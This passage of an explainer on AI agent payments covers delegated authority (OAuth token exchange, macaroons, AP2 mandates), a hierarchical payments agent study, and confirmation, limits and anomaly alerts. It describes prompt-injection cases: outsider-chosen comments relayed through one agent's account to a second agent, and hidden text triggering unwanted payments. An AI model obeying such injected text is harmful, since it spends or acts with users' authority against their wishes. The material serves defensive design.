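allowed = Ana's rights  AND  the agent's rights  AND  the delegated task
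```

Some of the technology for this is older than language-model agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard from 2020, defines tokens that name both a user and the program acting for that user. A token can also list the programs that passed the request along earlier, but only as a history, which a service must not use to decide on access.

Google researchers described another design, macaroons, in 2014. Whoever holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it but can't remove any. The travel agent could start with a macaroon for all of Ana's bookings, add "cancel this hotel room only, before 6 p.m.", and pass the restricted copy to the hotel agent. Even if an attacker controlled the hotel agent, they couldn't use that copy to cancel her flight.

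AP2 passes authority from a user to one agent in a similar way. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so someone who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key. But AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If Ana's agent passes her purchase to a second agent, the companies have to make their own arrangements.

A request can carry Ana's authority even if she didn't start it. In *I'll just call you*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Lisichkin describes agents that sorted bug reports and proposed changes in a Google software repository. An outsider could make them post comments containing text the outsider chose. If a second agent obeys comments from the first agent's account, the outsider gains the second agent's rights. The second agent should treat such comments as data and require a token from the person who made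 the request.

### Payment details outside the model's output

A chain of agents can also change details as it passes them on. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, February 2026), from Singapore Management University and Mastercard, describes a system that avoids this by storing payment details outside the messages between agents. A first agent receives the request and passes it to one of two supervisors, one for cards and one for payments. The supervisor chooses a task within its area, and a routing agent starts the fixed procedure for that task. Another agent reports the result.

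When the procedure needs a card number, it pauses and asks the user. Ordinary code checks the reply, for example with the checksum built into card numbers, and saves it in a state variable. Later steps read the number from there, so no model has to repeat it. Each group of agents and procedures can read only its own variables and a few shared ones, such as the user ID and card ID.

The researchers tested the system on 1,000 inputs, split equally among registering a card, listing cards, paying and irrelevant requests. With GPT-4.1, the system handled at least 99.6% of each group correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B, it completed only 4.0% of payments, mostly because the agents never started the right procedure. The payments were simulated, and the inputs were either ordinary requests or obviously irrelevant ones, so the results don't show how the system would respond to an attack.

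The paper claims that critical information "can never be tampered or hallucinated". This is plausible for a card number the user has already entered, as long as nobody can write to the state by another route. But a model still determines whether a message is a request to pay, so hidden text could trigger a payment that Ana didn't want, with her correct card number.

For the travel agent, the harness could store the offer and the payment when Ana selects them, and give the model a "book the selected flight" tool with no arguments. The model could no longer mix up two payment numbers. The harness would still need Ana's approval on a separate screen before it made the booking.

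### Confirmation, limits and alerts

Human confirmation outside the agent is the only common remedy that adds information about what the user wants. As with deletions, the service should write the confirmation message from its own records, so that Ana can spot the wrong date in "Flight on 14 June, $602.24". AP2 also lets a bank or merchant require an extra check through existing systems such as 3-D Secure, which card issuers use to verify online purchases.

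Confirmation screens take up users' time and attention. If 10,000 customers a day each spend 15 seconds on one, they spend about 42 hours in total. People who see many of these screens also tend to approve them without reading, and a customer who has delegated a purchase because she is busy doesn't want to see one at all. Confirmation is therefore most useful for payments that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

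A spending limit needs no attention once set, and it works even if an attacker controls the agent completely. But it allows every purchase below it, good or bad. The company should expect an attacker to use the whole allowance on every account they can get, so the possible loss is the limit times the number of those accounts. A lower limit reduces that loss but makes honest customers wait for staff more often.

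Anomaly detection looks for patterns that a fixed limit misses, such as 20 new accounts that all claim refunds of $95 within an hour. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 refunds a month are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Staff would get 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 8% of the alerts would be correct. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 91 hours a month reviewing them.

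Better data could reduce the false alarms. Payment mandates in AP2 have an optional field for risk signals from the approval screen. EMVCo's framework would let card companies see what a consumer authorised, information that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A card issuer could then compare a purchase with what the customer authorised as well as with their past spending.

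An alert also has to arrive before the money is gone. The travel company could hold flagged refunds for a day, which would give staff time to compare the accounts and delay most honest customers only briefly. It can't hold a booking for a day when the flight leaves in two hours, so it would have to ask Ana on her phone before issuing the ticket.
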